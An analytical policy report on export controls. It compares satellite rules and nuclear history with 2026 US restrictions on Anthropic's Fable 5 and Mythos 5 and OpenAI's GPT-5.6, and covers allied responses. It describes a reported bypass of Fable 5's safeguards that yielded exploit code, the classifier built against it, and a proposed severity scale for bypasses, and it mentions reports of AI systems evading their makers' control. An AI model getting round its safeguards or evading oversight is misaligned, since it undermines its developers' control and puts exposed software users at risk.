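The American share of the satellite market fell, but estimates of the decline depend on the measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) used manufacturing revenue. The trade magazine Via Satellite (2000) counted new contracts, while the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* and The Space Review gave overall market shares.

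| Source | Measure | Earlier US share | Later US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| Via Satellite | Contracts for geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (January–July 2000) |
| Los Angeles Times | Market share | 75% (1999) | 45% (2000) |
| The Space Review | Average market share | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (after 1999) |

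Hoffner disputes that the rules caused most of this. The industry records revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order, so many of the satellites counted in 1996–98 were ordered during an earlier period of ITAR control. The early 2000s also brought a recession and the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted several satellite operators. The American share had recovered to 69% by 2013, while the strict rules were still in force. The ITAR-free satellites had almost disappeared by then, and the best-selling model turned out to contain American parts whose suppliers had failed to get licences.

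Hoffner's point about delayed revenue is sound, but it does not apply to the contract figures, which fell soon after the rules changed. However, those figures cover only seven months, and the industry awards only a few dozen such contracts a year. The rules probably cost American companies some business without driving them out of the market. Hoffner also accepts that the recovery might have been stronger under lighter rules.

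Estimates of lost sales have a different weakness. Companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security that export controls had cost them between $988 million and $2 billion from 2009 to 2012. They were estimating deals that never happened, and they stood to gain from looser rules. Two organisations each reported losses above $100 million, so together they account for at least a fifth of the lower total.

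The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that treating widely available satellites as munitions had "no noticeable benefit to national security". Other countries sold equivalent equipment, so the controls could not stop a rival from getting it. When foreign buyers avoided American parts, the US government also lost information about what they were building. Much of the licensing work concerned exports to friendly countries. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 close partners and approved 95.7% of them without extra conditions.

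The departments still supported some controls. They warned that even ordinary communications satellites could give a country with little experience in space a basic military capability, and they wanted to keep refusing sales to China. They considered expert advice more dangerous than hardware. Yet the law required officials to monitor routine tasks, such as moving a satellite to its launch site, but did not require checks on some joint work on rocket engines.

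In 2014 the US government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's lighter controls but kept the ban on sales to China. Nobody seems to have established how much the controls slowed China's space programme, which is the question about them that matters most for American security. China launched the first test satellite of its own navigation system in 2000, and Hoffner called for research into whether the restrictions had delayed its progress.

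The satellite case is moderate evidence of displacement and good evidence of lost cooperation, including lost information about foreign programmes. It is also evidence that controls on physical items don't always work. Satellites are large, expensive and easy to trace, but denying access to ordinary models still failed because other countries made them too.

The comparison with AI is weakest on how quickly customers can switch to a substitute. A satellite operator needs years to redesign around a missing part, while a software company can sometimes move to another AI model in days. The comparison is stronger for research staff. Among universities that used the export control system, 28% told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the rules had changed their research spending, compared with 9% of companies. The bureau suggested that one reason was the deemed-export rule, which affects universities'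 foreign students and professors much as the June 2026 order affected Anthropic's foreign staff.

The satellite rules also stayed in force long after the government's own experts had come to doubt them. Congress had barred the president from removing satellites from the Munitions List, so the departments needed a new law to act on their findings. CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* describes a recent American space policy that orders officials to update export policies every two years. An AI restriction would need more frequent reviews, since a model can lose its lead within months.

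### How much a few cases can prove

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, argues that American export controls have tended to strengthen foreign competitors for decades, and expects chip controls to do the same for China. British nuclear weapons and French satellites partly fit this pattern. But writers tend to remember restrictions that failed publicly. If a government abandons a weapons programme early because it cannot buy the equipment, there may be no test or rival product for historians to study. A list of famous cases is therefore likely to make restrictions look less effective than they were.

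Historians also cannot test what would have happened if Washington and London had had an open nuclear partnership in 1946, or how satellite sales would have fared after 1999 without the dot-com crash. Hatz's review raises this problem for nuclear history, along with possible biases in the surviving record. Adding the encryption and satellite cases does not solve it, because the outcomes (a new nuclear power, exposed web servers and lost sales) are too different to combine. The United States also imposed the controls in all three cases, usually with a large technical lead, so they provide little evidence about how controls work when China or a group of smaller states imposes them.

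Hatz collects critics' more specific objections to the nuclear analogy. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Governments controlled nuclear research from an early stage, but private companies lead in AI. After Hiroshima, nobody could doubt what a nuclear bomb would do, whereas experts still disagree about the dangers of AI. AI systems are also harder to detect than nuclear weapons, and they change faster than treaties can.

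Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies are very different. Researchers have drawn a vocabulary for deterrence and arms control from nuclear history, and they can learn from its failed plans. That history also makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously, since governments once considered placing their most powerful weapon under international control.

This defends the analogy well as a source of ideas, but less well as a basis for predictions. The failure of the Baruch plan is a warning for AI only if a rival today would reject a similar offer for similar reasons. To judge that, researchers need evidence about present governments and about how quickly others can copy a particular model. Hatz adds that AI may develop so fast that the most relevant comparison changes before researchers finish studying it.

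## Case record: United States restrictions on AI models in 2026

In 2026 the US government went from watching an AI company restrict its own model to deciding when two companies could release theirs. Officials made most of these decisions in private, so the record consists mainly of a presidential order, letters, testimony to Congress and the companies' own statements.

Earlier attempts to hold back AI models had not involved a government order to a single company. OpenAI chose to release GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on model weights would have applied to exporters in general. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* When officials wanted to stop a model in June 2026, they therefore had to use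 powers written for other goods.

### Anthropic restricts its own model

Anthropic imposed the first restriction of the year itself, though no law required it to. In April it announced Mythos Preview, a model strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to put it on general sale. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Pickaxe's *Claude Fable 5 Review* puts their number at about 150, mostly banks, software companies and healthcare networks, but a vendor's blog is weak evidence for the figure.

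The announcement began the process that led to Executive Order 14409, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. A day before, the press had reported that the administration was considering whether to require clearance for new models.

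### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Officials had argued for weeks over how restrictive and how mandatory the testing should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.

The director of the National Security Agency sets the classified threshold for covered frontier models after consulting other officials. Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government up to 30 days' early access and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who receive the model next. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to identify the risks.

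The clause disclaiming mandatory licensing applies only to the order's section on frontier models, so it protects companies less than it seems to. The order leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, and gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. When the department required Anthropic to obtain a licence ten days later, it went against the idea of a voluntary system but probably did not violate the order's wording.

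### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached the company three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. He required a licence before any foreign national could access either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He raised the possibility that foreign military intelligence could use the models, but gave no supporting facts. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy seen by Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

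Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic shut down both models for everyone.

Most public information about the evidence comes from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company later traced the government's concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

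Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. Members asked him about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House about the models' guardrails. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on who had carried out the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

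Anthropic disputed both the danger and the procedure. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the demonstration. If Anthropic is right, a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same help from a Chinese product. The company warned that withdrawing models over bypasses this narrow would halt almost all new releases in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

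Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake and relied on its own tests. Some of its statements also support the government. It said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, so someone who broke through all its safeguards could gain much of that ability. Anthropic said nobody had found such a broad bypass, but expected that somebody eventually would. An official who took these statements seriously could reasonably have treated a narrow bypass as an early warning, although that does not explain why the model had to be withdrawn before the company could try to fix it.

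CAISI's findings might settle part of the argument. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler named the same centre when asked about the analysis behind the order. Both accounts could be true if the tests took place after 12 June, or if Lutnick gave more weight to the remaining risk than the researchers did.

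### The terms of reinstatement

The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that a licence was "no longer required" for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

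Many of Anthropic's Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, still had to wait for Mythos 5. On 30 June the company said it was coordinating with the government to widen access. By then it was consulting officials about who could take part in Project Glasswing, which it had set up in April without any legal obligation.

In return for the reversal, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to contribute to standards for later models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* described these commitments as apparently required to bring the model back online. Anthropic said its promises extended nearly two years of cooperation. It offered officials earlier access to models and their safeguards, notice of significant bypasses, and computing power for government tests.

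Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic maintained that the technique had only ever given access to ordinary defensive work. If so, the classifier made Fable 5 slightly less useful to defenders while barely hindering attackers.

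Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. Anthropic proposed four questions:

- How far does the bypass take a user beyond existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can others find out about it?

The first question is a test of marginal risk. If officials and the company had agreed on such a scale before June, they could have argued about scores rather than about whether any bypass justified a shutdown. But the companies drafting the scale would benefit from low scores, so a government would need to check the results independently.

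### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to start with a small group of approved partners. A source told Axios that they asked because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted all relevant parts of the government to test and approve it before launch. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

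OpenAI complied on 26 June. It said publicly that it was acting at the government's request, and Altman called the limited launch "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the company did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". By 8 July the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

Officials cited no law and published no test results. OpenAI may have agreed because it shared their concern, because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, or both. Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the June order, so fear of a similar order cannot explain all of its cooperation.

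### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick's letter depended on the claim that a foreigner who types a question into Fable 5 receives an export. Commerce had not previously made this claim about hosted software. If it is correct, Commerce can cut off most of the world from any American model by writing to its developer. Otherwise, the department may need a new rule or law.

The letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied the ban to people from every country, except lawful US residents. The essay in the Harvard Law Review calls this odd. The letter also did not specify any military-intelligence use that the models would serve.

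Both powers apply only if there is an export. Under the regulations, sharing technology or source code with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if there is a "release". A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the model weights probably receives a release, because the weights are the technology. A customer sees only the model's answers, not its weights, design or code. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The order therefore had a stronger legal basis for some of Anthropic's foreign staff than for its customers, who were far more numerous.

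The government could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code to run. A skilled person can, with effort, reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export. The essay argues that it would be inconsistent to treat a model's answers more strictly because somebody might laboriously copy the model.

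This comparison is persuasive about the existing text, but it does not settle what the law should be. Distillation may be much more practical than reverse engineering, so Congress could decide that hosted access needs its own controls and set limits on those controls.

Lawyers have considered other legal grounds for the restrictions. Alan Rozenshtein suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to make a controlled item. That would cover detailed help with a weapon, for example, but Lutnick restricted whole models. Sanctions law covers some cloud services but exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

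The procedure is also in dispute. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the export statute sets for identifying emerging technologies. In the same letter, published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), they asked whether other public models had the same abilities and whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one. His reported answer did not address public notice.

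The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June, in the federal court in Washington. It argued, among other things, that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. Such a quick reversal spares customers further harm, but it also makes it easier for a government to keep using a power no judge has examined.

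### The suspicion of political retaliation

The Trump administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, writes that the Defense Department had been fighting the company since February, after a dispute over a contract for classified work, and was in court defending its decision to label the company a "supply chain risk". In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director of CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

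The think tank concluded that the administration no longer deserved the benefit of the doubt, but accepted that the June action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. According to Kessler, officials acted on an assessment of the risk. In June, Anthropic did not allege retaliation and described the order as a misunderstanding.

The treatment of OpenAI offers a partial check on the suspicion, because the administration regarded the two companies' models as similarly capable.

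| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Reason given | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | Capability similar to that of Mythos |
| Evidence the government published | None | None |
| Legal basis | Export-control law | None cited |
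| Who had access at first | Nobody, then selected US organisations | A small group of partners known to the government |
| Broad release | Cleared on 30 June | Cleared by 8 July |

The administration also asked OpenAI to delay a model, which suggests that punishing Anthropic was not its only aim. But it treated OpenAI more gently, making the request without threatening penalties. Hostility toward Anthropic could explain the difference, and so could timing, since a company can postpone a launch more easily than it can withdraw a product that customers already depend on.

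The Next Web reported an anonymous claim that the order might also have been connected to fears that a China-linked group would reach Mythos through the bypass, but cautioned that this was not confirmed. If officials had such intelligence, it would justify much of their haste and fit the military-intelligence power that Lutnick cited better than anything the government has made public.

### The unpublished framework

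Executive Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary system. A White House official said they finished on time, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 4 August the White House briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

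The president had ordered the threshold to be classified, but not the framework. The administration still kept the framework from the public. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official said, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The reported contents therefore come from anonymous people whom the White House had briefed.

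According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The government's review involves officials from several agencies and lasts up to 30 days. During that time, the developer must keep the model in a highly secure environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it. Axios reported that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be and whether any foreign governments would qualify.

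The framework excludes open-weight models, perhaps because nobody can recall published weights or because companies that favour open models influenced it. If Axios's sources described the text correctly, the exclusion gives developers an incentive to choose the one kind of release that cannot be reversed, because they could avoid the review by publishing their weights.

Critics on the left and right call the result de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) used that description in June, before the framework existed, citing the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress argued in August that officials now set the standards, choose the early users and decide the release date, as a licensing authority would. It feared that a president could favour a company in which he had a financial interest, or give one political party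 early access to a powerful model.

The critics' best evidence is an exchange at the July hearing. Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the president's order. The scheme is hard to call voluntary because he linked refusal to a restriction on sales.

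This pressure remains even though the June order is legally weak. A developer might win in court after months, but it would lose sales in the meantime. Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit group, noted in a court filing that two of the leading companies were reportedly preparing very large public share offerings. A company preparing such an offering has a strong reason to avoid a public fight with the government.

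The restrictions differ from an ordinary licensing system, which has published criteria and a way to appeal. In August five Democratic senators asked for both in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They asked how officials would distinguish between an isolated bypass, a fault that a developer could repair, and a capability too dangerous to release. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions would encourage customers to choose Chinese models. Anthropic has also called for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on model releases, but he told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

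Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says they revealed very little. The government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement made in September, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) was asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

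Meanwhile the administration began paying more attention to what developers do with their own systems. In September, after reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. On 3 December the chairs of his AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the administration's nonbinding accord with frontier developers. One goal is to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Outside audits could reveal dangers inside a company that a ban on foreign customers would not reduce. As of November, the administration had not said how it would check that companies kept their promises.

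### Limits on the testing centre

On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. The report described this as a pause while officials carried out the June executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report.

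Members of both parties took the report seriously. Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish again (Senator Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick asking him to justify blocking the centre's reports. Both relied on press reports, so their letters do not independently confirm that the instruction existed.

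CAISI still published some work after June. It released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it had completed on 8 July. Later that month it published a joint evaluation of another Chinese model with its British counterpart, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But Khanna wrote that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. By November the Associated Press was reporting, in the article carried by ABC News, that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. It therefore seems that the instruction was real but did not stop all publication at first.

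Both July assessments concerned Chinese models. Publishing them helped foreign and American users avoid unsafe products, and it also served American companies that compete with the Chinese developers. Budd made the second point openly when he praised the centre for comparing Chinese models with American ones. Publishing weaknesses only in a rival's models would leave people less informed about the American models that many of them use. There can be good reasons to delay a report on an American model until a weakness is repaired, since describing it earlier could help attackers, but they would not justify withholding the report permanently.

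The centre's funding and changes of director also affect how much confidence the June order deserves. Kessler relied on the centre's ability to assess models, but it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Burns was removed as director in April, and the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

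### What would have happened without the order

These events do not show whether the June order made anyone safer. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after it went on sale, so some attackers may have used it before the ban. The public record would look the same whether the order prevented a serious attack during the 18 days that followed or prevented nothing.

The improved safeguards are the clearest change that followed the order, but they may not have required it. Anthropic says it routinely investigates and repairs bypasses, and Amazon was already one of its partners. A private message from Amazon's researchers might have led to the same classifier without a shutdown. But the threat of losing its main product may have made Anthropic act faster and promise the government more than it otherwise would have.

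The harm from the restrictions is almost as hard to measure. Defenders in Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. To measure it, researchers would need to know which flaws those defenders would have found in that time, and whether attackers found any of them first. Some organisations presumably used older models instead.

GPT-5.6 does not show what would have happened without the restriction on Fable 5, because OpenAI had different safeguards and customers, and officials restricted its model before the public had it. Even if GPT-5.6 caused no known harm after its broad launch, Fable 5 might still have caused harm during the 18 days, and GPT-5.6 might have been safe without the limited launch.

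Better records could reduce the uncertainty. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, so investigators with access to the data from 9 to 12 June could have looked for people using the bypass. The government could disclose, at least to legislators with security clearance, whether it knew of a group preparing to exploit it. Evidence of a planned attack would considerably strengthen the case for the order. If officials had no evidence beyond the Amazon report, the case would depend on whether Fable 5 was more useful to attackers than the models that stayed on sale.

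## Case record: how allies and China responded

The June 2026 order shut out America's allies along with its rivals. If restriction drives other states to race, to withhold their own technology or to find new suppliers, some should have done so in the following months. Many governments promoted home-grown AI that year, but many of their plans were older than the order. A plan is evidence of a reaction only if it began after 12 June or changed because of the order.

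### Allies ask for access

European officials objected within days. By 14 June, the European Commission was studying what the order meant for users in the EU (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*).

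The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" with the United States. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session on access to frontier models. The G7 Research Group notes that AI company chiefs had never attended such a session.

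French President Emmanuel Macron looked for a way around the order. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks about supplying the most advanced models through "trusted partners". Macron argued that Europe needed Mythos to strengthen its cyber defences, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. G7 leaders discussed the plan, but techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports no agreement on it. In a joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

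ICTbusiness' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for structured access to frontier models and a trade framework for chips that excludes China. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an international forum to set testing standards. Both companies sell models abroad, so they had a commercial interest in ending the dispute. Amodei's plan would have repaired cooperation among allies but kept up the pressure on China, which might make a Chinese reaction more likely.

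Access to US frontier AI was still causing tension among NATO allies as their leaders prepared to meet in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. In *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote that Washington had widened some allies' access through Project Glasswing, but European governments still wanted more and were building AI for their own defence. Stanciuc expected the summit's official business to barely address the subject.

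Public accounts of the two meetings mention requests and complaints but no threats to withhold anything in return. Europe had something to withhold, since the Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce advanced chips. The requests did not secure a settled right of access, and the White House's August testing framework apparently left the question of access open.

Some governments then turned from access to oversight. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Unlike a ban on foreign users, mandatory tests would bind the developers themselves.

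### Plans for home-grown models

Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, linked the June events to a rush for "sovereign AI", meaning AI under a country's own control. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the shutdown a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. Techzine reported that a Commission spokesman called it "a further illustration" of why Europe needed technological sovereignty.

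The word "further" matters because the main European plans came before Lutnick's letter. France and Germany held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025 and set up a task force to define the term (German Marshall Fund, *TransatlanTech Insider*, 2025). The Commission presented its technological sovereignty package on 3 June 2026 (SEMI Europe, *EU Policy Brief*, 2026), nine days before the letter.

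The package aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to attract €120 billion of investment in chips by 2035, according to DigiconAsia. But the European Parliament and the member states expected to negotiate for 18 to 24 months, so it could not have helped a European company that lost access to Fable 5 in June.

The Commission also plans up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026) reported in October that the Commission expected to choose the builders in early 2027. The programme dates from 2025, when the Commission spoke of up to five centres, and the increase may be unrelated to the June order.

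Britain's plans were older too. In 2025 its government set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British AI companies. Outside Europe, India chose the start-up Sarvam in April 2025 to build a national model, and South Korea picked five teams for a similar project that August.

Most of what was new after 12 June was pressure to spend more. The European AI Forum, an industry group whose members could expect some of the money, called for an emergency summit and triple the public funding for European models, including the existing projects OpenEuroLLM and SOOFI. Electron Libre wrote in *Fable 5 when reality catches up with European talk of sovereignty* that Europe already had plenty of plans but lacked results.

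The shutdown therefore seems to have strengthened the case for existing projects, but there is little evidence that it started new ones. Budgets agreed in 2027 would be a better test of its effect, since governments need time to fund a response.

It is also uncertain whether European models would make the world more dangerous. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the risk depends on the gap between the two leading teams, which a European developer that stayed well behind them would not change. Such a developer might reduce Washington's power to cut allies off from AI without pressuring the leaders to neglect safety.

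### Pax Silica

While the allies were complaining about access to models, many of them were joining the United States in a supply chain pact. The State Department launched the pact, Pax Silica, at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Pax Silica Declaration*. The pact covers the AI supply chain from mines and chip factories to data centres, and aims to make members less dependent on single suppliers. China dominates the supply of some of the minerals involved.

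In March, France asked for more time before the EU began negotiations because it feared the pact would mainly serve American economic interests, according to Agence Europe's *France requests more time to authorise European Commission*. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France presented the pact as an attempt to colonise Europe.

The other governments still went ahead. The member states' representatives approved EU participation on 3 June "without discussion", according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). The Commission signed on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), while Fable 5 was still offline. The Commission could easily have postponed the ceremony if the shutdown had badly damaged European trust.

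The EU gave up little by signing, however. The declaration was not legally binding and left the EU free to make its own rules, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. The Commission had also planned to ask the US to commit to letting Europe buy advanced chips without export restrictions. Fear of losing access to a supplier can therefore motivate countries to join its group as well as to leave it.

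The State Department met more resistance in November, when it proposed turning Pax Silica into a broader pact on economic security. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and the risk to their regulatory autonomy.

*美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 that draws on European and American reports, adds that some EU member states wanted objective criteria for what counted as "sensitive technology" and "critical infrastructure". They feared that Washington could otherwise use the terms to press its allies into new restrictions. They already resented the American rule of January 2025, which never took effect but would have given some EU countries better access to advanced chips than others.

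The United States wanted the text to refer to superintelligence. The Commission asked for a note explaining that the EU understood this to mean artificial intelligence, the term used in EU law. A footnote in the final text says that some participants understand the word this way.

Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Commission did not get authority in time to sign, but American officials expected it, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within the week. It is unclear whether they did, and Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) mentioned only the original ten on 24 November.

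The declaration sets up five working groups and says that members will protect sensitive technology together. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it contains no automatic trade bans or treaty obligations. Its funding is uncertain. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this the government had spent or committed.

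China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by criticising closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI. In the Philippines, a partner country, tens of thousands of people protested against a planned Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026).

### When an excluded ally still gains

An American official could reply to the allies that a restriction protects them too. A criminal gang that cannot use Mythos 5 cannot use it to attack a hospital in Lyon or Ohio. France might then be safer even though French defenders cannot use the model either.

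Restricting an AI model makes an allied country safer if it hinders attackers more than defenders. Suppose, for illustration, that a restriction prevents a fifth of the attacks on the country's hospitals, but the remaining attacks succeed more often because defenders have also lost the model. The country gains as long as the success rate rises by less than 25%. Successful attacks fall by 8% if the rate rises by 15%, but increase by 4% if it rises by 30%.

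Nobody has measured these quantities for June 2026, but the case for the restriction is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* judges that Chinese models are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon but can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could probably find a substitute.

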